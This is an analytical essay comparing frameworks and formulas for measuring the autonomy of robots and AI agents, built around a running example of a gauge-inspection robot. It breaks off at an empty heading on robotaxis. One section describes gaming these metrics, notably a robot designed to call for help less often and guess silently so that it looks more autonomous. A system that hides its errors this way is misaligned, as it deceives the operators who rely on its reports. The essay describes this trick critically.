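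Some of the scores depend on which robot the assessor has in mind. A large robot can cross a ditch that stops a small one, while the small one can cross a bridge too narrow for the large one, so it is unclear whether a ditch makes surroundings complex in general or only for certain robots. The group also asked whether an ant and a fully independent robot have the same level of autonomy. It concluded that both might get the top score for independence, but in such different contexts that the shared score would mean little.

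If a robot's rating is the average of its ratings on every mission in every setting, somebody has to break down each mission and test the robot on it in each setting, which the group admitted would take enormous effort.

The framework is more convincing as a way of writing requirements. The plant manager could ask for a robot that scores at least 8 for independence in surroundings rated 5, and reject one that reached 8 only in an empty corridor. Huang and colleagues suggest that the risk of sending a robot on a mission grows with the gap between the levels the mission requires and those the robot has. Using the framework this way doesn't require an overall number. Two assessors must still agree on what a 5 looks like, but a single plant can settle that with a few photographs.

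By the end of 2007, standards for search-and-rescue robots and undersea vehicles already used or cited the ALFUS glossary, while the group was still debating the scales and weights for scoring. In January 2008, according to slides from NIST, the effort moved to SAE, the organization behind the automation levels for cars, as a committee on performance measures for unmanned systems.

### Rating the machine apart from any mission

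Some engineers left the mission out of their measure because of the cost of testing. Durst, Gray and Trentini (2011), in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level*, wanted to calculate a figure for ground vehicles from component tests alone. Durst, Gray and Trentini (2013), in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, extended the idea to other unmanned systems. They called the measure non-contextual autonomy potential, or NCAP. It predicts what a robot could do, whereas ALFUS requires extensive trials and gives a result for one mission in one place.

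NCAP divides a robot into four layers. Perception collects data, modelling turns the data into something like a map, planning finds a course of action, and execution carries it out. The autonomy level depends on how many layers work without a person:

- Level 0: the robot has sensors but builds no model from them, like a drone with several cameras that a pilot steers throughout.
- Level 1: it builds a model, for instance by recognising objects, but a person still steers.
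- Level 2: it also produces plans, but a person has to pick one.
- Level 3: it carries out its own plan with no human input during the mission.

A second score covers the quality of the components. According to roboticlab.eu, a robot that fails completely at its mission, but does so autonomously, has the same autonomy level as one that succeeds. Keeping the two scores separate prevents readers from mistaking a good camera for independence, but combining them brings that risk back.

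The inspection robot would be at level 2 because it offers its operator three camera positions and waits for a choice. But on a round with no hidden gauges, it would never need to ask, so it would qualify for level 3, the top level. The definition of that level refers to human input "during its mission", so the robot's level still depends on the mission.

In *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Hertel, Donald and colleagues (2021) tried NCAP on seven small drones. Three were at level 3, one at level 1 and three at level 0. They based the component score on ten features, including flight time, weight, top speed, camera resolution and the number of pre-programmed behaviours. NCAP does not specify how to combine such features, so they compared five ways of doing so.

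Drone E came first by every method, but the other drones' ranks varied. With all features weighted equally, drone B came last by three methods, sixth by a fourth and second by the fifth. The methods used the same features and weights, and differed only in how they converted minutes, grams and metres to a common scale.

Hertel and colleagues prefer a weighted product, which multiplies the features together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance:

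$$P = \prod_i \phi_i^{\,w_i},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, with a negative weight for features such as charging time, where less is better. Changing the unit of a feature multiplies every drone's $P$ by the same amount, so the ranking by components stays the same. This is a real improvement on the sums.

The original NCAP added the component score to the autonomy level. Hertel and colleagues object that the level sorts drones into classes while the component score is a quantity, so they plot one against the other and measure each drone's distance from zero:

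$$D = \sqrt{N_{\rm AL}^2 + N_{\rm CP}^2},$$

where $N_{\rm AL}$ is the autonomy level and $N_{\rm CP}$ is the component score. This does not solve the problem. It still treats the levels as evenly spaced, and it makes the answer depend on units again. Drone A, which avoids obstacles and lands by itself, is at level 3 with a component score of 2.48. Drone F is at level 0 with a score of 3.81. Their distances are 3.89 and 3.81, so A is slightly ahead. If the speeds were in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, every component score would rise by about 14 per cent. The distances would be 4.12 and 4.33, and the drone with no autonomy would win.

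The published results contain a similar reversal. When Hertel and colleagues weighted the features by importance and used the product, drone A ended up farther from the best drone than any of the three at level 0. From the distances alone, a reader would conclude that drone A was the least autonomous of the seven, although it was one of the three most autonomous.

Even a perfect way of combining the scores would leave out what many buyers most want to know, which is whether the robot can do a particular job in particular surroundings. They can't tell from flight time and camera resolution whether a drone can work inside a smoky building, or from a list of sensors whether the inspection robot can see past a pipe. Hertel and colleagues say that NCAP measures potential, not performance on a task. They also compare only small drones, so the method can't yet be used to compare different kinds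 of robot, a use that might justify ignoring the mission.

Durst, Gray and colleagues soon brought the mission back in *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (2014). They proposed "mission performance potential", which predicts how well a robot could do on a given set of missions at a given level of autonomy. They calculated it for a drone that had to track a target and compared the prediction with field tests. Under this measure, more autonomy can make performance worse, and the same robot can do well on one mission and badly on another. Durst and colleagues also remark that people who work with unmanned systems had not validated and adopted any single measure of autonomy.

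### Four weapons on three scales

Diplomats at the United Nations have struggled to discuss rules for autonomous weapons because they have not agreed on which weapons are autonomous. To help, Alwardt and Krüger (2016) proposed three scales in *Autonomy of Weapon Systems*. Two resemble ALFUS axes. One rates the surroundings from 1 (a fixed position on a battlefield) to 4 (a civilian area), and the other rates human control from 1 (total control) to 4 (no control over when the weapon acts or what it does). The third scale rates "system intelligence" instead of the mission, from 1 (a simple on-off sensor) to 7 (a machine that can assess any complex changing situation as a human operator would).

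Alwardt and Krüger placed four weapons on these scales, including the Reaper, an armed drone controlled by a crew on the ground, and the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends a ship at close range. They stress that the values are estimates, meant only as examples.

| Weapon | Surroundings (1–4) | Lack of human control (1–4) | System intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper drone | 2, 3 or 4 | 2 | 4 |
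| Phalanx gun | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cruise missile | 2, 3 or 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Anti-personnel landmine | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The landmine has the least human control of the four and the least intelligence. Nobody supervises it, and it can only detect a footstep. A scale that measured only independence would rank it as the most advanced weapon in the table, above a gun that can track and shoot down a missile. The absence of human control is therefore not a capability, since it may only mean that people have left the device unattended.

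Adding up the scores would hide this, as it did for the washing machine. The landmine's total is 6, the same as a cruise missile's at its lowest value for surroundings. The three scales also have different lengths, so intelligence can contribute up to seven points to the total and human control only four.

The cruise missile's score for control is the most debatable value in the table. The missile may fly a long way with nobody steering it, yet it counts as under total human control because the scale treats actions that people fixed in advance as controlled. By that rule the landmine could count as controlled too, since somebody fixed its single action in advance. The difference must be that the people who launch the missile have chosen its target and roughly when it will strike, while the people who lay a mine do not know who will step on it or in which year. The scale would be clearer if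 it made this distinction explicit, because a commander can hardly answer for whoever steps on a mine in the same way as for a chosen target.

The landmine scores 1 for surroundings because it sits still on a battlefield. The table does not show that this score can change after the war. If the mine is still in the ground when farmers return to the field, its score rises to 4, even though the mine itself is the same. Alwardt and Krüger suggest that their three scales could mark out a region where using a weapon may conflict with the law, such as when a crude system acts on its own in a complex civilian setting. The mine enters that region once the farmers return.

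## Formulas based on goals, uncertainty and observed behaviour

An assessor who uses ALFUS has to judge most of the scores before averaging them, so the result depends on the quality of those judgements. Some engineers have instead tried to calculate autonomy from what a robot achieves, how much uncertainty it copes with, or its observed behaviour.

### Multiplying goals by uncertainty

Panos Antsaklis treats every autonomous machine as a control system, a device such as a thermostat or autopilot that measures what is happening and corrects it. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), he calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals $G$ under a set of uncertainties $U$ if it can achieve all the goals, despite all the uncertainties, without outside intervention. He argues that calling a machine autonomous without naming both sets is like calling a solution "optimal" without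 saying what it optimises.

Uncertainty belongs in the definition because designers with perfect knowledge of a machine and its surroundings could program every movement in advance. An airport train comes fairly close to this because it runs on rails and little varies except the flow of passengers through the doors. A car, by contrast, has to deal with traffic lights, weather and pedestrians who step out unexpectedly.

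The formula is

$$L = M_G \times M_U,$$

where $L$ is the level of autonomy, $M_G$ is a number that reflects how many goals the system achieves and how complex and important they are, and $M_U$ is a number that reflects how many uncertainties it copes with and how large and frequent they are. Antsaklis also writes this as $L = P \times R$, where $P$ is performance (a measure of the goals) and $R$ is robustness (a measure of the uncertainties). A cruise control that can hold its speed on steeper hills has gained robustness. One that also keeps its distance from the car in front has gained performance.

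A second definition replaces the uncertainties with the help that the system needs. Antsaklis assumes that the two are inversely proportional, so that a system needing twice as much help copes with half as much uncertainty by itself. If $M_I$ measures the interventions and $M_I \times M_U = 1$, the formula becomes

$$L = \frac{M_G}{M_I}.$$

A simple thermostat can keep a house comfortable without wasting energy only if someone resets it at bedtime and when leaving the house. A smart thermostat with occupancy sensors reaches the same goal with fewer interventions, so it scores higher on autonomy.

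Multiplying has an advantage over averaging. Under ALFUS with equal weights, a bomb-disposal robot that a technician steered throughout tied with the inspection robot, because the hard mission made up for the lack of independence. With a product, $L$ is close to zero if the robot copes with almost no uncertainty by itself, however ambitious the goals are.

Under this definition, some comparisons need no numbers. One robot is more autonomous than another if it can do everything the other can, in all the same conditions and some harder ones. But often each robot can do something the other can't, and then the answer depends on how the assessor turns goals and uncertainties into numbers. Antsaklis gives no general procedure for this and accepts that comparisons become more complex when the goals differ.

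His example shows how much depends on the choice. He applies the formula to the SAE levels for cars and gives every car 10 for goals, because the goal is always to drive as well as a person on any normal road. He then offers two ways to quantify the interventions.

| SAE level | Interventions, first version | Autonomy | Interventions, second version | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
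| 1 | 1/2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1/10 | 100 | 1/10 | 100 |

Depending on the version of Antsaklis's calculation, a level 4 car has either 80 per cent or 5 per cent of the autonomy of a level 5 car. Antsaklis remarks only that the constant linking intervention and uncertainty takes different values in the second version.

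The order of the cars stays the same here because they all have the same goals, but it can change when their goals differ. Suppose a level 4 shuttle gets 6 for goals because it drives only in the town centre, while a level 3 car gets 10. The car scores higher in the first version, 60 to 48, and the shuttle scores higher in the second, 3 to 2.5.

### Scoring the inspection robot

Taken literally, the definition excludes the inspection robot, because it requires a system to achieve all its goals and the robot misread four gauges even with its operator's help. Antsaklis does allow goals that include a probability, such as reading each gauge correctly 90 per cent of the time. But one round is weak evidence that the robot meets that goal. A robot that was right only 85 per cent of the time in the long run would read 36 or more of the 40 gauges correctly in about one round in four.

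The version based on interventions is the easiest to apply, because the plant already has the figures. If $M_G$ is the number of correct readings and $M_I$ is the operator's time in minutes, then

$$L = \frac{36}{6} = 6$$

correct readings per minute of help. If $M_I$ is the number of calls instead, $L = 36/4 = 9$ correct readings per call.

The choice of unit can change which robot ranks higher. If a rival robot reads 32 gauges correctly and makes two calls of four minutes each, it scores 4 per minute and 16 per call, so the inspection robot scores higher per minute but lower per call. Field researchers use different units. *AURA* (2026), on a wheeled robot that drove about 2.8 kilometres of pavement, reports the human share of the operation and the number of emergency interventions per 100 metres. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports the average time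 and distance between interventions.

The formula also fails for a robot that never calls anyone, because it then divides by zero. Antsaklis avoids this in the car example by setting the smallest possible intervention at 0.1. Had he set it at 0.01, the level 5 car would have scored 1,000 instead of 100, and the ratio of its score to every other car's would have been ten times as large.

### Entropy before and after an operator helps

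Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty from information theory, could supply one of the missing numbers. George Saridis and Kimon Valavanis brought it into robotics in the 1980s, when engineers needed machines that could "perform autonomously in uncertain environments" (Saridis and Valavanis, 1988, *On The Theory Of Intelligent Controls*).

In *Architectures for Intelligent Machines*, Saridis applies the idea to a robot for construction work in space. When the robot receives a command, its planner strings simple actions together into possible plans and chooses the plan with the lowest entropy. It may keep the plan with the next lowest entropy in case the first fails. After each attempt, the planner updates its probabilities to favour what worked.

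Shannon's formula for entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits, $n$ is the number of possible actions and $p_i$ is the probability of action $i$. $H$ is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

Valavanis (2018), in *Entropy as a Unified Measure to Evaluate Autonomous Functionality of Hierarchical Systems*, brings people into the calculation as a constraint on the probabilities. These must always add up to 1. A person's intervention adds a second condition,

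$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i p_i = c,$$

where $c_i$ is a weight attached to action $i$ and $c$ is a bound.

Suppose the inspection robot reaches a junction and could go ahead, back, left or right. If it has no reason to prefer any of them, each has a probability of 1/4, and the entropy is

$$H = -4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

The operator sees steam in the corridors to the left and right and rules both out. In the formula, left and right get a weight of 1, the other two get 0, and the bound $c$ is 0. This forces the probabilities of left and right to zero. Ahead and back now have a probability of 1/2 each, so

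$$H = -2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Valavanis also measures how far the probabilities are from complete uncertainty. In bits, this distance is $\log_2 n - H$, and it rises from 0 to 1.

The effect on the robot's autonomy is much harder to determine. According to Valavanis, "minimization of uncertainty corresponds to maximization of autonomy / intelligence", which would mean that the operator's help has made the robot more autonomous. If the operator had ruled out a third direction, the entropy would be zero and the robot's autonomy would be at its maximum, even though the operator would have made the whole decision.

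According to Antsaklis, higher entropy can mean more or less autonomy, depending on whether the goals vary. If two systems achieve the same goals, he considers the one with higher entropy more autonomous because it copes with more uncertainty. When the goals vary, he says that lower entropy implies more autonomy because the system can achieve more goals.

The contradiction probably arises because there are two kinds of uncertainty. One is in the surroundings, and a robot should score higher for coping with more of it. The other is the robot's remaining uncertainty about what to do, which should be low if the robot is capable. Neither measure shows who removed the robot's uncertainty, which is what matters for autonomy.

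A more useful calculation would measure the robot's and the operator's contributions separately. Suppose there are 12 equally promising places for the camera around a hidden gauge. The robot narrows them down to three and the operator picks one. The entropy starts at $\log_2 12 = 3.58$ bits. The robot removes 2 bits and the operator removes the other 1.58, so the robot did 56 per cent of the narrowing.

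Entropy also measures confidence, justified or not. Suppose the robot at the junction had assigned a probability of 94 per cent to going left, into the steam, and 2 per cent to each of the other directions. Its entropy would have been only 0.42 bits. When the operator ruled out left and right, the entropy would have risen to 1 bit. On Valavanis's reading, this good advice would have made the robot less autonomous, although the same advice made the undecided robot more autonomous.

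He nevertheless claims in his slides that "one measure fits all", and his review article, *The Entropy Based Approach to Modeling and Evaluating Autonomy and Intelligence*, presents entropy as a single measure of autonomy, intelligence and precision. The idea is appealing because engineers can calculate entropy for a robot's planning, internal communication and motors, and then add up the results. But a robot that confidently drives into steam has low entropy and poor precision, so the claim seems wrong at least for precision.

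Newer work uses entropy for a narrower purpose. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) concerns robots that an operator directs remotely. The software estimates which of several goals the operator has in mind, then divides the entropy of that estimate by the highest possible entropy for that number of goals. It uses the result to adjust the robot's autonomy continuously. This use of entropy is easier to defend because entropy only has to measure how uncertain the software is about the operator's goal.

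*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) instead describes an AI agent's autonomy using four numbers from information theory. One reflects how far the agent forms its beliefs independently of its supervisors, a second how far it acts outside what they have approved, and a third how far its objective diverges from theirs. The plant manager might welcome an inspection robot that scored high on the first, since it would find things out for itself, but would want it to score zero on the third.

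### Judging a machine from outside

Both approaches assume that the assessor knows the machine's goals or the probabilities inside its software. Pittman's measure is for an observer who knows neither, such as a soldier who sees an unfamiliar drone.

The software takes a record of the machine's actions from the observer's sensors and a lookup table of how people perform the same actions. In Pittman's example, a table for cars might describe a left turn by its speed, duration and angle. The software turns each action into a symbol, so that a stretch of behaviour becomes a string, like letters in a word. It then calculates the edit distance between the machine's string and the human one. In its simplest form, this is the smallest number of symbols that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one string into the other, so "cat" and "cart" have an edit distance of 1.

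In Pittman's notation,

$$L \equiv \epsilon\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} H_a,\ \sum_{t=0}^{T} O_a\right),$$

where $H_a$ stands for the human actions, $O_a$ for the observed ones, $t$ for a moment in time, $T$ for the total time and $\epsilon$ for the edit distance. The sums seem to mean only that the actions are strung together in order. A score below 2 corresponds to SAE level 1, a score from 2.0 to 2.9 to level 2, and so on up to 5.9 for level 5. Pittman treats the result as a minimum, since an observer may not have seen everything the machine can do.

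A larger distance means more autonomy, so machines score higher the less they behave like people. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a drone that a person steers badly by remote control may move very strangely and so score higher than a self-driving car that has learned from human drivers and moves as they do. The measure also has no score for level 0, so even the remote-controlled drone would count as level 1.

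Another difficulty is that a robot could rise through the levels just because somebody watched it for longer. In the inspection example, suppose the human inspector goes to a gauge, aims a torch, reads the dial and records the figure. The robot goes to the gauge, aims its camera, finds a pipe in the way, goes somewhere else, aims again, reads and records. Its string has two extra symbols, so it scores 2 and reaches level 2. If the same thing happens at the next two gauges, the total is 6, which is above the top of the scale. Pittman wants a normalised score but gives no rule for adjusting it to the length of the observation.

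The algorithm also ignores any action missing from the table, and it calculates the distance only if the observed actions match the human ones. If "match" means identical strings, the distance is always zero. The inspection example works only if "match" means the same kinds of action, in any order and any number. Even then, a drone that did something no human pilot could do would get no credit for it, although by Pittman's reasoning this should be the best evidence.

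Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework and reports no test of it. He warns that it depends on good sensors and that an opponent could distort it by behaving deceptively.

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, instead score software agents by reading the code that runs them, checking how much impact the agent can have and how much oversight people have over it. This saves money and avoids the risk of running the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats the interactions between agent and user as crucial evidence. It proposes that the agent first try a task alone. A user then gives whatever help the agent requests and keeps a log, from which an assessor works out the level. For the inspection robot, an assessor could learn from the code that it can call its operator, but would need a log to learn that it did so four times in an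 hour.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) turns such a log into a continuous score for AI agents that manage company supplies. It distinguishes delegation, in which someone hands over a task, from consultation, in which the agent asks for information or approval but keeps the task, and collaboration, in which both work on the task together. The inspection robot's calls would count as consultations.

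Unlike Pittman, Trumpler and colleagues tested their score. They used a simulated version of the beer distribution game, in which the firms in a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped the firms nearer the brewery and harmed those nearer the customers. They conclude that autonomy is separate from capability. The result fits that conclusion, but a score that measured nothing would also be only weakly linked to costs, so the test is little evidence of whether their score measures autonomy.

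### Whether two teams would get the same number

To use the full version of Antsaklis's formula, a team has to list the goals and uncertainties, decide how much weight to give each, and test the robot under every combination that matters. Two teams would probably list different uncertainties. For example, one might count "poor light" once, while the other counts glare, shadow and darkness separately. The version based on interventions requires only a log of the operator's help and a count of what the robot achieved. Two teams with the same log would get the same number once they had agreed on the units.

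Calculating entropy requires a probability for every possible action. Some planning software calculates these probabilities, but many robots follow fixed rules and don't, so the team would have to estimate them from repeated trials. The result also depends on how finely the team divides the options. If an engineer splits each of the 12 camera positions into two almost identical ones, there are 24. The robot still offers the operator three, but it now removes 3 bits out of 4.58, and its calculated share of the work rises from 56 to 65 per cent.

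Dividing by the maximum entropy only partly solves this problem. At the junction, the entropy after the operator's advice was 1 bit. A team that still lists all four directions has a maximum of 2 bits and a normalised figure of 0.5, so it would report that the operator had halved the uncertainty. A team that drops the two directions the operator ruled out has a maximum of 1 bit and a figure of 1, so it would report that the robot was as uncertain as it could be.

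Pittman's measure requires the least knowledge of the machine but the most preparation. Someone must first record people doing everything the machine might do, preferably with the same kind of sensor the observer will use. Two teams that recorded different people, or divided "read the gauge" into different numbers of steps, would get different distances.

Officially backed formulas also depend on judgement. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025), on robots that steer instruments through blood vessels, describes a "degree of autonomy" from an international technical report on medical equipment. The assessor scores four functions from 0 (manual) to 1 (autonomous) and averages the scores. A robot that scores 0.75 on every function gets the same overall score as one that scores 1 on three functions and 0 on the fourth, although the second robot needs a person to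 perform the fourth function.

### Raising the score without improving the robot

A designer whose contract depends on a score has a reason to look for shortcuts. Measures become unreliable once people aim for them, which economists call Goodhart's law.

With Antsaklis's formula, the simplest shortcut is to make the robot ask for less help than it needs. Suppose the designer changes the inspection robot so that it calls about only one of the four difficult gauges and guesses the other three. If all three guesses are wrong, it reads 33 gauges correctly with 1.5 minutes of help, and

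$$L = \frac{33}{1.5} = 22.$$

The score has risen from 6 to 22 because the robot now misreads three more gauges without telling anyone.

The designer could also add easy goals. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) links a richer set of goals to broader autonomy, provided that the system can operate reliably. It separates targets the system must reach from constraints it must never break, and notes that constraints alone do not ensure progress. If avoiding each restricted area counted as a goal, the inspection robot could achieve all of those goals by never leaving its charger.

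A programmer could manipulate entropy in a similar way, by exaggerating the robot's confidence so that it acted on a slight preference as if it were certain. The robot would make the same choices as before, but its entropy would fall and, on Valavanis's reading, its autonomy would rise. A designer could raise a score on Pittman's measure by making the robot drive in a small circle before each gauge.

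Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, are unusually open about this problem. Their formula is

$$\alpha = I\left(1 - e^{-C/\lambda}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the autonomy, $I$ is the share of all interactions that the machine starts, $C$ is the complexity of its task and $\lambda$ is a benchmark for the most complex task that current technology can manage. They apply it to a coffee machine, weighting each interaction by how many seconds it lasts. The machine accounts for 90 of the 125 seconds, so $I$ is 0.72. They set $C$ at 0.5 by their own judgement and $\lambda$ at 1, which gives an autonomy of 28 per cent.

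If the same machine took twice as long over everything it did, it would account for 180 of the 215 seconds, and its autonomy would rise to 33 per cent just because it was slower. The score also depends on the benchmark. If technology advanced until $\lambda$ was 2, the original machine's autonomy would drop to 16 per cent even though it still made the same coffee, so nobody could compare scores from different years without knowing the benchmark for each.

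Beernaert and colleagues accept that any system can easily score highly if it has a great deal of freedom and is cut off from everyone else. They rule out the worst abuses by assuming that the system still performs satisfactorily. The formula doesn't check this, so evaluators must test performance separately.

A better defence is to include task success in the measure. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does this for software agents that may need human approval for risky actions. It measures the share of tasks that an agent completes successfully with at most $k$ interventions per task, and plots that share against $k$. The two ends of the curve are the agent's results with no help and with unlimited help. The paper criticises earlier comparisons between one agent's result with no help and another's with unlimited help.

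Suppose that each gauge is a task and that the inspection robot's four calls concerned four different gauges, all of which it then read correctly. The original robot and the one that guesses compare as follows:

| Version of the robot | Correct with no help | Correct with at most one call per gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Calls about four gauges | 80% | 90% |
| Calls about one, guesses three | 80% | 82.5% |

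Guessing doesn't improve the designer's results in either column. The same work also proposes counting the total interventions on successful tasks. Guessing would reduce that count from four to one, so a buyer who looked only at the count would pick the worse robot. A designer could also improve the curve without improving the robot, by persuading the plant to test it on gauges that are easier to see.

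## Comparing the robot with a human worker

A buyer who suspects that a test was too easy can give the same test to a person. If the gauges are easy to see, the human inspector will also read more of them correctly, and the robot's score will look less impressive. Engineers have also used people as a standard without testing them. Some put a human pilot at the top of a scale, and others base the robot's requirements on the job it takes over.

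### A human pilot at the top of the scale

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory wanted a way to track how close drones were to doing a pilot's job. His chart, in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002), has eleven levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the drone can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fly while a person steers it remotely |
| 1–2 | Follow a plan loaded in advance, then switch between plans |
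| 3–4 | Respond to faults and unexpected events, then adapt to them |
| 5–6 | Coordinate with other drones, then cooperate with them as a group |
| 7–9 | Understand more and more of the battlefield, in the end as part of a swarm |
| 10 | Do the whole job with little guidance, as a good pilot would |

Each level has criteria under four headings: perception, analysis, decision making and capability. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) traces these to the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a fighter pilot's account of how people react in combat.

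The chart suits an air force that expects its drones to fly in groups. Its upper half is hard to apply to anything else, because every level from 5 to 9 involves other vehicles or a battlefield. The inspection robot looks for another view when a pipe blocks a gauge, so it might reach level 3 or 4, but it works alone and can't go higher. The human inspector also works alone, so by the same criteria they would get no higher than level 4, far below the level that is supposed to represent a person.

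Gyagenda and Roth also cite a trial in which researchers tried to classify six unmanned aircraft using ten frameworks, including Clough's. Only four of the frameworks could classify all six aircraft, and only one did so without ambiguity. That framework still did not distinguish an aircraft that could fly unsupervised from one that a person flew remotely.

### Requirements drawn from the human job

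Gyagenda and Roth's own framework starts from how firms evaluate jobs. They take four characteristics of human work, and their weights, from a 1946 handbook on job evaluation and translate each characteristic into one that describes a robot's task.

| Human job | Weight | Robot task |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 50% | Capability |
| Responsibility | 25% | Reliability |
| Effort | 15% | Responsiveness |
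| Working conditions | 10% | Complexity of the surroundings |

The surroundings have no metric of their own, because harder surroundings show up as stricter requirements for reliability and responsiveness. None of the later formulas uses the weights.

The assessor first lists the requisite capabilities, meaning the smallest set that the task demands. For driving there are seven, among them keeping to a position in the lane and detecting objects. Extra abilities earn nothing. Each capability then gets a required precision and a required response time, and the robot's results become two ratios:

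$$C_{\rm rel} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\rm ref}}{\sigma^2_{\rm act}}, \qquad C_{\rm res} = \frac{t_{\rm ref}}{t_{\rm act}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors (how widely they scatter), $t$ is the response time, "ref" marks the requirement and "act" marks what the robot achieved. The ratio is 1 if the robot exactly meets a requirement and drops to zero if it misses.

The level of autonomy depends on which requirements the robot meets. At level 4 it meets all of them everywhere it operates. At level 3 it is fast enough only in some places, at level 2 it is precise enough only in some places, and at level 1 both limits apply. Level 0 covers every robot that a person controls or supervises.

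The degree of autonomy records how far the robot exceeds the requirements:

$$D = n^2\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{C_{{\rm rel},i}\,C_{{\rm res},i}}\right]^{-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of capabilities. A robot that only just meets all seven driving requirements gets $D = 7$. The sum of reciprocals keeps one brilliant capability from making up for a mediocre one.

In their first case study, Gyagenda and Roth invent two vehicles and a world with only motorways and built-up areas. Four of the seven capabilities show how the calculation works.

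| | Motorway limit | Built-up limit | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position error | 0.57 m | 0.29 m | 0.30 m | 0.15 m |
| Heading error | 1.5° | 0.5° | 1.0° | 0.3° |
| Sideways speed error | 1.0 km/h | 1.4 km/h | 0.7 km/h | 1.0 km/h |
| Objects detected | 95% | 95% | 98% | 96% |

Vehicle B meets every requirement in both settings and reaches level 4. Vehicle A is too imprecise for built-up areas, so it stays at level 2. On motorways, however, A has the higher degree, 27.5 to 23.5. B holds its position far more exactly than a motorway requires, but its sideways speed error is right at the limit, and that one capability accounts for almost half of the sum. If B cut the error to 0.7 km/h, its degree would rise to 30.4, above A's.

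B's degree falls from 23.5 on motorways to 19.2 in built-up areas, although the vehicle is the same, because the requirements are mostly stricter there. The degree therefore measures how far the vehicle exceeds the requirements, and relaxing a requirement raises it. Gyagenda and Roth criticise California's count of driver takeovers because a company can improve it by picking easy routes. Their framework lets manufacturers as well as regulators set requirements, so a manufacturer could likewise raise its vehicle's degree by setting looser ones.

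The reliability score for capabilities that either succeed or fail is also flawed. It uses the variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success, so a detector that finds 2 per cent of objects would get the same score as one that finds 98 per cent. Checking the success rate first would fix this.

The second case study is the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government contest in which robots searched tunnels and caves for hidden objects. Gyagenda and Roth show that the rules contained requirements of this kind without stating them as such. Teams had 60 minutes, and a report counted only if it placed the object within 5 metres of its true position. The five false reports allowed implied a variance of 0.099 for physical robots and 0.160 in the simulated contest. The organisers left most other requirements for the teams to work out.

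Suppose the plant manager requires the inspection robot to match the human inspector's results of 95 per cent accuracy and one minute per gauge. The robot achieves 90 per cent and takes a minute and a half, so it scores zero on both ratios. If the requirements were 85 per cent and two minutes, it would pass both, with a degree of 1.9. In either case, because it calls an operator, its level is 0, the same as a remote-controlled machine's.

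Neither case study includes measurements of human performance. The road requirements are based on lane widths and curves, so a vehicle could reach level 4 and still drive worse than most people, or fail a requirement that most people would also fail.

### Building a human baseline

How a robot compares with people depends on which people are tested, and this can vary even within one test. *Roboclock* (2026), a set of 60 timed robot tasks, bases some of its easiest time limits on documented human performance. The easiest limit for using an injector is 33.7 seconds, the average for untrained adults, but the one for securing a tourniquet is 24 seconds, which comes from trained providers. A robot that met both limits would have matched the average untrained adult at one task and trained providers at the other. The hardest tourniquet limit is 5.4 seconds, less than a quarter of the trained providers'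 time, so a robot could fail it and still be faster than they are.

The second decision is how much the people should know beforehand. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times software engineers on programming tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of these engineers as new hires or freelancers, not as people who already know the project. A plant comparing a robot with its workers has the same choice. An inspector with ten years' service knows which gauge sticks, while a temporary worker with a map does not. The robot may have a map but no memory of the previous week.

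The person can either work through the robot's camera and controls or walk round the plant. Working through the robot gives both sides the same body, so the comparison isolates the robot's decisions. If the person walks round the plant, the comparison also covers sight and movement. An engineer who wants to improve the software needs the first comparison, while a manager deciding whether to send the robot or a person needs the second.

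The measured human time also depends on how failed attempts are counted. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR had about four human attempts at each of its 228 tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose two engineers finish in 30 and 60 minutes and two give up. The human time is then $\sqrt{30 \times 60} \approx 42$ minutes. If the failed attempts took just as long, a manager who kept hiring engineers until one succeeded would pay for about 85 minutes of work on average. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) corrects for failure in this way on some tests but not on METR's own tasks, where many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI model, such as not trying hard.

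Finally, the same definition of an error should apply to the robot and the inspector. An inspector who writes "glass too dirty to read" has not read the gauge, but that note is more useful than an invented number. If the plant counts such a report as an error for the robot, it should count it as one for the inspector too. Applying the same definition to both has been the hardest part of comparing self-driving cars with human drivers.

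### Robotaxis against human drivers

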